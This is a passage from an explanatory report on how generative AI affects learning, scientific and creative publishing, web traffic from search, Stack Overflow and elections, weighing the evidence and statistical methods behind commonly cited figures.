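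These figures don't measure cheating, because drafting an assignment with a chatbot is cheating only if the teacher has forbidden it, and PISA asked students how often they did it but not whether they were allowed to. Students also under-report drafting with AI. In an experiment at Middlebury, 17% of those with access to AI said they had used it to draft text, but chat records showed that 29% had. The experiment's rules allowed this, so these students had less reason to hide it than students who could be punished.

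Detection software cannot establish whether a student used AI. At Middlebury, it flagged as AI-generated 6.6% of the text from students who were not allowed to use AI, although two supervisors were watching the room. Some students may have used AI anyway, some flags may be false alarms, and some students may write in a style similar to AI's. A teacher could not tell these cases apart with the software alone.

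### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

"Your Brain on ChatGPT", a study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, drew wide attention in 2025, often as evidence that chatbots damage the brain. Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes on their heads recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

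The claim of a lasting effect comes from a final session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had used no tools tried ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part, about nine in each group (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). Former ChatGPT users were less engaged than people who had written without tools from the start. But those people had already practised writing without tools in three sessions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study, so lack of practice could explain the difference without any lasting harm.

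Connectivity in an EEG study is a statistical measure of how closely signals from different parts of the scalp rise and fall together. It can show that two groups' brains were working differently during a task, as you would expect if one group was composing sentences and the other was reading and pasting them. Such a difference does not show that a brain has lost an ability. To show that, researchers would have to measure people before they started using chatbots and again after months of use, and compare them with similar people who did not use them.

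The study coined the term "cognitive debt" for the reduced engagement it found, and other researchers soon adopted it. *Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a critique by psychologists in Vienna and Dresden, argues that the results "could be interpreted more conservatively". The finding about recall is plausible, since people tend to remember less of what they did not write. The Turkish and Anthropic trials are much better evidence that handing work to AI reduces learning, because they tested what people could do.

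### How reviews arrived at very large gains

At the other extreme, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan reported in May 2025 that ChatGPT raised students' performance by 0.87 standard deviations. Their paper was a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 51 earlier studies. Some commentators hailed it as among the strongest evidence that AI improves learning, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026 (Wang and Fan, *Retraction Note*, 2026). GovTech reports that the notice mentioned "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without saying what they were.

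Other papers that pool the same kinds of study can go wrong in the same way as the retracted one. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into standard deviations and takes a weighted average. Larger studies usually count for more, but when results differ widely, the standard method gives all studies fairly similar weights. For example, three short classroom studies might find gains of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 because students kept the chatbot during the test or because the comparison class got less teaching, while a fourth study that lasts a full term and tests everyone without AI finds 0.1. With equal weights the average is 0.7, and adding more short studies would narrow the confidence interval without making the average more accurate.

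The average can depend heavily on which result a reviewer records from each study. In the Turkish trial, the tutor version's result was +1.26 for practice scores and −0.01 for the exam, and only the exam measured learning.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) found no significant difference in effect between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and studies of the much better GPT-4, or between short and long courses. Its explanation is that ordinary coursework rarely needed the stronger model. Another possibility is that many of the pooled studies measured students' work while they were using a chatbot, and even the older model was good enough to improve that work.

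Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments on AI and learning, leaving out their own, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That is less than a quarter of the retracted figure, but still more than most educational programmes achieve. The experiments tested very different tools, from chatbots that give answers to tutors built by teachers, so the average does not predict the effect of a particular tool in a particular school.

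## How much published text AI now writes

Detection software cannot prove that a chatbot wrote a particular essay, but estimating AI's share of a million texts is easier because researchers don't need to know which ones it wrote. Chatbots use some words more often than people do, and researchers can measure a rise in those words across all the texts, even if a person could have written any single one.

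### Counting surplus words

In 2024, the word "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts 28 times as often as earlier trends predicted. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for such words in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts. For each word, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend in a straight line to 2024, and counted anything above that projection as surplus. They left out 2023 because some authors were already using ChatGPT that year.

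Suppose a word appears in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022. If that trend continued, the word would appear in 13% of abstracts in 2024. If it actually appears in 18%, the surplus is 5 percentage points. Each abstract counts only once, however often it uses the word, so this surplus means that AI wrote or edited at least 5 of every 100 abstracts.

The true share is usually higher, because AI edits many abstracts without adding that particular word. If researchers knew how often the word appears in AI-assisted abstracts, they could calculate

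AI-assisted share = (observed − human) / (AI − human),

where "human" is the projected 13% and "AI" is the word's frequency in AI-assisted abstracts. If that frequency were 33%, the share would be 5 / 20, or 25%. Nobody knows the frequency for real papers, so Kobak and colleagues report only the surplus, as a lower bound.

The word "potential" alone had a surplus of 5.2 percentage points. Counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set raised the lower bound. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. The final estimate is that AI helped with at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. For comparison, a set of four words about the pandemic, including "covid", had a surplus of 6.9 points in 2021.

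The bound weakens as writers learn to avoid the tell-tale words. In the example, suppose AI still helps with 25% of abstracts, but writers now delete the word so often that it appears in only 18% of those. It then appears in 14.25% of all abstracts, and the bound drops from 5% to 1.25% even though AI use hasn't changed. A new model that overuses different words would have the same effect. If people start using the words chatbots overuse in their own writing, the surplus grows, so it is a true lower bound only if that effect is small, as Kobak and colleagues think it is.

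Deleted words also make countries harder to compare. The bound was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors in the second group may use AI more, but native English speakers may also be better at noticing and removing its odder phrases.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Two of the same researchers later found a way to estimate the share itself. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, chose sets of words so large that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one. The unknown frequency in the formula is then close to 100%. They applied this to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, projecting from 2018–2022:

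| Share with signs of AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% is the share of papers in which AI helped with at least some part, not the share of text that AI wrote. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had helped with 68% of random 255-word passages from discussion sections in December 2025, and 32% of those from methods sections. In many of these passages AI may only have corrected the English.

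The estimate depends on a projection that now runs three years past its last baseline year. If 98% of papers contain a word from the set and 80% would have done so without AI, the formula gives 18 / 20, or 90%. If people have picked up the vocabulary themselves, so that 90% of papers would have contained such a word without AI, it gives 80%. The estimate gets some support from a survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which over 70% of respondents were using AI for writing assistance by mid-2025. It is fairly safe to conclude that most new biomedical papers involve AI, but the exact figure is less reliable.

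### Comparing papers with samples of AI text

Liang and co-authors developed another method, which needs samples of both kinds of writing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sets out the formula, in which a collection of papers is a mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ.

P is the pattern of word frequencies in human sentences, Q is the pattern in AI sentences, and α is the AI share. Software finds the value of α that makes the sentences in the collection most likely. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to American research grants. It derives P from 6,000 grant abstracts from 2021 and Q from GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts.

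If the calculation uses a single word that appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the new ones, α is 1 / 4, or 25%. But if scientists use a different chatbot, or ask it only to fix their grammar, the word might appear in just 3% of the AI sentences they publish, and the right answer would be 50%. This is a serious weakness in practice. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams applied mixture models to the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35% and 18%.

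*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) applies the Liang method to 1.1 million papers and preprints up to September 2024. AI use rose steadily. Its share was highest and grew fastest in computer science, and was lower in mathematics and the Nature journals. Kobak and colleagues cite the method's early 2024 estimates of 17% for computer-science preprints and 7% for the Nature journals.

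These figures are hard to compare with shares of papers because α can be a share of sentences, as Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*. If AI wrote 17% of sentences, it could have written 17% of the papers in full or about one sentence in six in every paper.

### Detectors, news articles and web pages

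Commercial detectors classify each text separately, and researchers then count how many are flagged. This count can overstate AI's share when the true share is small. If a newspaper publishes 2,000 articles and AI wrote 100 of them, a detector that catches 90% of AI articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag 90 AI articles and 95 human ones. The apparent AI share is then 9.25%, nearly double the true 5%, and more than half of the flagged articles were written by people.

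Researchers can correct the total with the same formula as before, (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives 5%. But they need the detector's error rates for the kind of writing they are studying. Holzwarth and colleagues cite several studies that found detectors inaccurate, and the Middlebury experiment showed how hard it is to tell false alarms from real AI use. Running the detector on articles from before ChatGPT gives a good measure of false alarms in news, though not of how much AI text it misses. False alarms matter less when AI's share is large. If AI had written 1,200 of the 2,000 articles, or 60%, the same detector would flag 56% of the 2,000.

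Estimates for web pages depend even more on the sample than on the detector, because nobody has a complete list of pages. A sample of newly published articles leaves out old pages, shops and forums, so it cannot show that AI wrote most of the web. Suppose a newspaper has 1,000 pages, 5% of them written by AI, and a million visits spread evenly across them. An automated advice site has 9,000 pages, all written by AI, and 10,000 visits. AI wrote about 90% of the pages on the two sites, but only 6% of visits were to those pages. Claims that "most of the web" is AI-written usually refer to the share of pages, but people tend to take them to mean the share of visits.

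### What mathematicians disclose

Researchers could also count papers that disclose AI use, but few papers do. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that a Peking University team found only 76 disclosures of AI writing tools in more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, though 70% of journals had clear rules on the matter.

Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers on the preprint site arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

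De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 papers posted in two fields of mathematics during one week of September. In about 35% of them, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and in 5%, only for things like language and figures. Another 4% had a statement that no AI was used, and 56% had no statement about AI. The share that used AI for the mathematics could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the papers without a statement did, to 91%, if all of them did.

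Disclosure of AI use can rise faster than the use itself. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement on AI use, and several promised to add one. Springer has told the editors of at least one journal that it will require such statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. The disclosures also don't measure AI's share of the text, since AI may have found a proof that a person wrote up, or only polished the writing.

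### Whether scientists publish more

According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, signs of AI are more common in papers whose first authors post preprints more often. AI may help these researchers write more, or researchers who already write a lot may adopt it sooner.

A third explanation is the way researchers identify AI users. Suppose every scientist uses AI and each paper has a 20% chance of showing signs of it. Someone with one paper has a 20% chance of being counted as a user, while someone with five has a 67% chance. The scientists counted as users would then publish more than the rest even if AI had no effect on anyone's output. A convincing study has to avoid this bias, for example by randomly choosing who gets the tool.

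Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence from Qi and co-authors that AI has led to more submissions and faster reviewing. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that mathematics submissions to arXiv have risen sharply in recent times and that AI-written papers are inundating journal editors. More submissions may just mean more work for reviewers, so they are poor evidence that science is advancing faster.

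Evidence on quality is also indirect. In 2024, estimated AI use was at least 25% in *Sensors* and 20% in *Cureus*, a journal with simplified review, compared with at least 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The gap may arise because selective journals reject more AI-assisted papers, but they also take longer to publish, so more of their 2024 papers date from before authors adopted AI. The clearest sign of harm is a rise in references to papers that do not exist, which Holzwarth and colleagues describe as evidence that scientists sometimes fail to check what AI gives them. This rise does not show whether the typical paper has become worse.

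### More books, fewer readers for each

Amazon gained about 120,000 new e-books a month in late 2022 and about 300,000 a month in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The figures come from the economists Reimers and Waldfogel, whose paper *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) describes the increase as a tripling since 2022. Using a detector from Pangram Labs, they found AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. If the share was 55% in late 2025, about 135,000 new books a month contained no detectable AI text, which is still more than the total in late 2022.

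Average quality fell, as measured by sales ranks, star ratings and the number of ratings per book. An average can fall without any existing book getting worse. If 100 books keep their 50 readers each and 150 new books arrive with 10 readers each, the average drops from 50 to 26. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of modestly used books increased. Most of the gap in use between AI books and others came from differences between writers who use AI and those who don't. The gap is much smaller between books by the same writer with and without AI.

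The economists estimated consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, to judge whether readers benefited. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, put the increase from AI books at 7% in 2025, while the latest abstract calls it only modest. The increase is far smaller than the growth in the number of books.

People buy some books that contain AI text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) matches the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon to daily sales records. Books in which a detector found more than 25% AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, but still sold on a commercial scale. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so their sales don't show that readers were happy to buy AI writing.

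### Half the uploads, a few plays in a hundred

The gap between supply and audience is widest in music. The streaming service Deezer runs software that detects fully AI-generated tracks:

| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer's own announcement, gives the October figures, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives the earlier ones. Judging by these shares, other uploads held steady at about 95,000 a day between January and April, so the AI tracks added to the usual supply.

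AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) reports that 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI music make up less than half a percent of all streams on the platform.

Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so their low streaming figures don't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Listeners on Spotify, a rival service, have streamed AI-generated bands millions of times without being told how the music was made, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

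## AI answers in search and visits to websites

People who write for the web now compete with AI-written pages and with the AI answers that search engines place above their links. Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search for all US users in May 2024. These are generated summaries that usually appear at the top of the results page and link to some of the pages they draw on. By mid-2026, 43% of US Google searches produced one, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026). Many website owners complain that Google uses their work to answer questions and then sends them fewer readers.

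### How often people click

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. The records showed which pages people visited but not what Google had displayed, so Pew repeated every search in April and found that an AI summary appeared for 18% of them.

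People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. The 8% is a share of visits, not of users as Fortune (2025) reported.

The gap between 8% and 15% does not isolate the effect of the summaries, because Google shows them for some kinds of search far more than for others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Suppose people click a result in 18% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches for a quick fact, whether or not they see a summary. If website searches make up a sixth of the searches with summaries and three-quarters of those without, the click rates would be 8% and 15%, matching Pew's figures even though the summaries had no effect.

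Google has dismissed studies of lost traffic as flawed, saying they used the wrong time frames and skewed sets of searches, according to PPC Land. The complaint about skewed searches is hard to apply to Pew's study, which used everything a broadly representative panel typed into Google for a month. The complaint about timing is fairer, because Pew checked for AI summaries weeks after people had searched and so probably misclassified some searches as having or lacking one. However, errors of that kind usually make the difference between two groups look smaller than it is.

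In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Pew data, controlling for the length and form of each search and for differences in how often people click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an AI summary appeared, though the difference was smaller for longer searches. The researchers make no causal claim, because searches with the same form can have different purposes.

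### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and followed them for two weeks in early 2026. A randomly chosen 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, a browser extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.

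| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, where Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

AI summaries reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared, or by 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's revised figures. The reduction across all searches was smaller, about 19%, because 58% of searches produced no summary. Headlines usually give the larger number, but a website's loss depends on the share of its readers' searches that produce a summary.

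The trial also helps to interpret the gap Pew found. When the extension hid the summaries, searches that would have produced one led to 0.61 clicks, almost as many as the 0.66 for other searches. Among these users, the difference between kinds of search that had made Pew's comparison doubtful was small, and the summaries accounted for most of the gap.

Google argues that summaries make searching easier, so people may search more and visit as many websites in total. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People without summaries made 5 fewer searches than the comparison group's 98 (95% confidence interval from 22 fewer to 12 more). The difference in total clicks was clearer. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made about 16 clicks in two weeks, and those who didn't see it made 4 to 12 more.

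Google has also said that the clicks websites still get are higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they clicked through to or how often they left immediately.

Hiding the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with Google, how good they thought its information was or how easily they felt they could find things. Over 95% had not noticed a change or weren't sure. This suggests that people would hardly miss the summaries, but the survey did not test whether they had found correct answers, and few people would notice saving ten seconds on a search.

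A second trial, by Wang and co-authors, had 1,100 participants. According to Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points, and forcing people to use AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. People in the AI Mode group also trusted Google less, were less satisfied and used rival search engines more often. Agarwal and Sen saw a similar drop in clicks in AI Mode, but they treat the result as exploratory because so many people in that group removed or bypassed the extension. People who choose AI Mode may like it better than those forced to use it.

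### Wikipedia in three languages

Few trials could recruit enough people to measure the loss of visits to a single website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the timing of Google's launch of AI Overviews to measure the loss to Wikipedia. AI Overviews reached the United States in May 2024 but were not part of ordinary search in Germany or France that year. The researchers compared search engines' referrals to about 500,000 English articles with referrals to the German versions of the same articles, and did the same with the French versions.

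After the launch, visits from search to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German ones and 4.8% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. These declines are far smaller than the 38% in the trial, mainly because many of the searches showed no summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries for a minority of searches in 2024.

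The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison. The loss is 16.5% when measured against Japanese articles over a shorter period after the launch. The main data begin in December, only five months before the launch, so the researchers cannot check whether summer searches normally fall by different amounts among English and German readers. They calculate that the result would no longer be statistically significant if the trends had later diverged by somewhat more than 40% of the largest change seen before the launch. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure at all. Some loss is likely, but the 5% estimate is uncertain.

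Counting all of Wikipedia's readers is harder because some bots pass themselves off as people. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views in recent months were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation had noticed an unusual rise in apparently human visits in May 2025, many of them from Brazil, and found that much of the rise came from bots built to avoid detection. The decline appeared only after it improved its filters and recalculated the figures for March to August. The foundation attributes the decline to generative AI and social media, but a comparison of one year with the next cannot separate their effects.

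### News sites and other publishers

Searches that end without a click to a website were becoming more common long before AI Overviews. Google already answered simple questions with text copied from websites. These searches rose from 49% of Google searches in 2019 to 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026, according to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026). The share grew by a little over 2 points a year up to 2024 and by about 4 points a year since, so AI summaries may have sped up the trend.

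Visits to publishers from Google Search fell by 34% in a year, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat summarised in *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*. Small publishers lost 60% of these visits and large ones lost 22%. *A 2026 study of search behavior* (Kalau, 2026) reports the same 60% loss over two years, which would make the yearly loss much smaller. Total traffic to publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, because many readers arrive by other routes.

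Chatbots have not replaced the visits that websites lost from search. They supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views from referrals, even though referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025. Liu cites an estimate that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions lead to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. ChatGPT's referrals also go less often to sites that depend on advertising, according to PPC Land.

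Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026. *AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026) describes an analysis of 963 websites by Ahrefs, a company that sells search data. Median clicks fell by 8.8% between the four weeks before the launch and the nine days after it. Those nine days overlapped with the French summer holidays, and the analysis had no comparison group to show how much clicks usually drop then. The share of appearances in search results that led to a click, which holidays should affect less, fell by 5.7% overall and by 23.1% on sites where more than a fifth of searches produced an AI summary. *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (Rijo, 2026) describes five French sites, of which two lost around half or more of their clicks and two held steady.

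Stories about single companies often blame AI for losses that began earlier. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years.

The effect on income depends on how a site earns money. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume that advertising brings in about $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At that rate, a site that gets a million search visits a month and loses 34% of them would lose between $3,000 and $10,500 a month in advertising, plus any subscriptions those readers would have bought. That loss could force a small specialist site to close, but it would be a tiny share of a national newspaper's income.

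### Free to leave

Until 2026, a website could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by removing them from Google's results or giving up the text that describes them there. After an order from Britain's competition regulator, Google added a setting that removes a site from the summaries without affecting its ordinary ranking, and opened it to every website on 31 August 2026. Many websites might be expected to opt out of the summaries if they hurt websites so much.

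Almost no websites left Google's AI Overviews. Liu looked at 14,871 sites that block AI companies from collecting their text, the group with the clearest record of refusing AI. A week later, more than 99.5% of them still appeared as sources in AI Overviews, and by mid-November there was still no sign of sites leaving.

A publisher's choice to stay is weak evidence that summaries are harmless, because leaving does not remove the summary. Google can write it from a competitor's pages, and the publisher then loses its link as well as the clicks. Publishers might all be better off if they left together, but each one is still better off staying.

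### Questions that nobody asks in public

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has lost more than any other large site for which good figures exist. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
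| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% in the eight and a half years before ChatGPT. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) attributes much of the early decline to strict moderation, which from 2014 closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. But if the number had kept falling at its average pace from before ChatGPT, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

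In an early difference-in-differences study, published in 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs linked the sharper fall to ChatGPT. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was little help at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had dropped by 25% relative to these sites. No comparable estimate covers the far larger fall since then. Some of the later losses may be indirect, because programmers have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer.

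A website loses a reader when someone reads an AI summary instead of visiting, but when a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the exchange also leaves no public answer for the next person. Stack Overflow's head of community replied that people who predict the site's death are mistaking a new way of finding knowledge for the loss of the knowledge itself, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). This is true of the millions of old answers, which are still online, but less so of problems with software released this year, whose solutions may now exist only in private chats.

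The 2024 study found that experienced users cut back about as much as beginners and that post quality did not change, so the early losses were not just duplicates, though many of the missing questions probably were repeats that added nothing. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports later research that also found expert contributors leaving.

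The evidence on contributions to other sites is thinner. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and co-authors which found that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its release than other articles did. The study found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less. Liu cites research which found that photographers whose pictures were included in an AI training dataset left their photo-sharing platform at a higher rate than others and uploaded less.

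On Reddit, by contrast, Google's AI Overviews seem to have increased contributions. The overviews often link to Reddit discussions, and daily comments rose by about 12% in the communities the overviews could draw on. The growth was mostly in advice, opinions and personal experience, and it largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode.

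## Elections, deepfakes and political persuasion

Worries about AI and public information have centred more on elections than on publishers' lost visitors. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. The best-known fear was of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that AI generates or alters to show things that never happened.

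### Counting the fakes of 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case on WIRED magazine's list of known AI uses in 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were parodies or chatbot errors, and many were attempts to improve campaign material. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he had typed.

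For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. The best-known fake of the year was a phone call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The street magician who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator could have recorded much the same message without AI.

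The difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars hardly matters for one recording, but 10,000 different recordings would cost $10,000 at $1 each and $3 million at $300 each. Kapoor and Narayanan argue, however, that the hard part of spreading a falsehood is getting people to see and believe it, and that AI does not make this easier. They add that false stories spread mostly among people who already agree with them and are not very critical of their quality.

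"Cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing, remained common. One slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. Another cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated ones.

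The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also found few cases. It identified AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held between January 2023 and its report of May 2024, according to TechInformed. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the institute later confirmed 16 viral AI fakes or pieces of AI disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the European elections. In written evidence to the British parliament, the institute said AI had not mattered more because there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who saw deepfakes often already shared their political slant.

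### What a count cannot show

A list of deepfakes includes only those that someone noticed and reported. It can easily miss fakes that circulate in private message groups, and it misses any good enough to fool everyone. It can also include videos that aren't deepfakes. WIRED's list contained one made with a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their small total might partly reflect missing entries, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began four months earlier, had only 133.

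Counts of deepfakes also don't measure their effect on votes. If a deepfake reached 200,000 of a state's 4 million voters and changed the minds of 1% of those who saw it, it would shift 2,000 votes, or 0.05% of the total. A change that small could decide a very close race, but no opinion poll could detect it. When researchers report "no evidence" that AI changed a result, they are ruling out only a large effect.

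The stronger argument against a large effect in 2024 is that the most damaging falsehoods did not depend on AI. PolitiFact quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive the two major false stories of the campaign's last weeks, which were about immigrants eating pets and the federal response to two hurricanes.

A fake can also have an effect without fooling anyone. Researchers who study political deepfakes told PolitiFact that the fakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties. The Turing Institute's final report on 2024 also found that AI content had amplified harmful narratives, according to UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024). *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious to lower their legal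 and reputational risk. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between deceptive and non-deceptive uses, much of this material would count as harmless.

### The 2026 midterms

The forecast returned two years later. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and repeated the warning for the November 2026 US midterms. This time AI-generated material was much more common, and most of what researchers counted was in paid political advertising:

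| Date of report | AI-generated ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | almost 170 | $80 million |
| 16 October | more than 220 | |
| 19 October | | $137 million |
| 12 November | | $187 million |

The figures come, in order, from Franz and Ridout's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026); Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026); Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026); and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The trackers may have counted differently, so the growth from row to row is approximate.

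Deck reports that the final total, $187 million, was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 election cycle. That implies less than about $62,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mainly because campaigns had hardly started using AI in ads. The total measures what campaigns paid to get the ads seen, not what they saved by making them with AI. Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90% of the ads. Many showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes, and most carried no notice to viewers that AI was used.

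Republicans then had a bad election. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) lists James Talarico, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas, among the candidates most often deepfaked. These results make it unlikely that the ads had a huge effect, but they may have had a smaller one. A candidate who won by two points might have won by three without them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar places that saw different numbers of AI ads. They would also need to know what the same money would have achieved if spent on ordinary attack ads, which can also be misleading.

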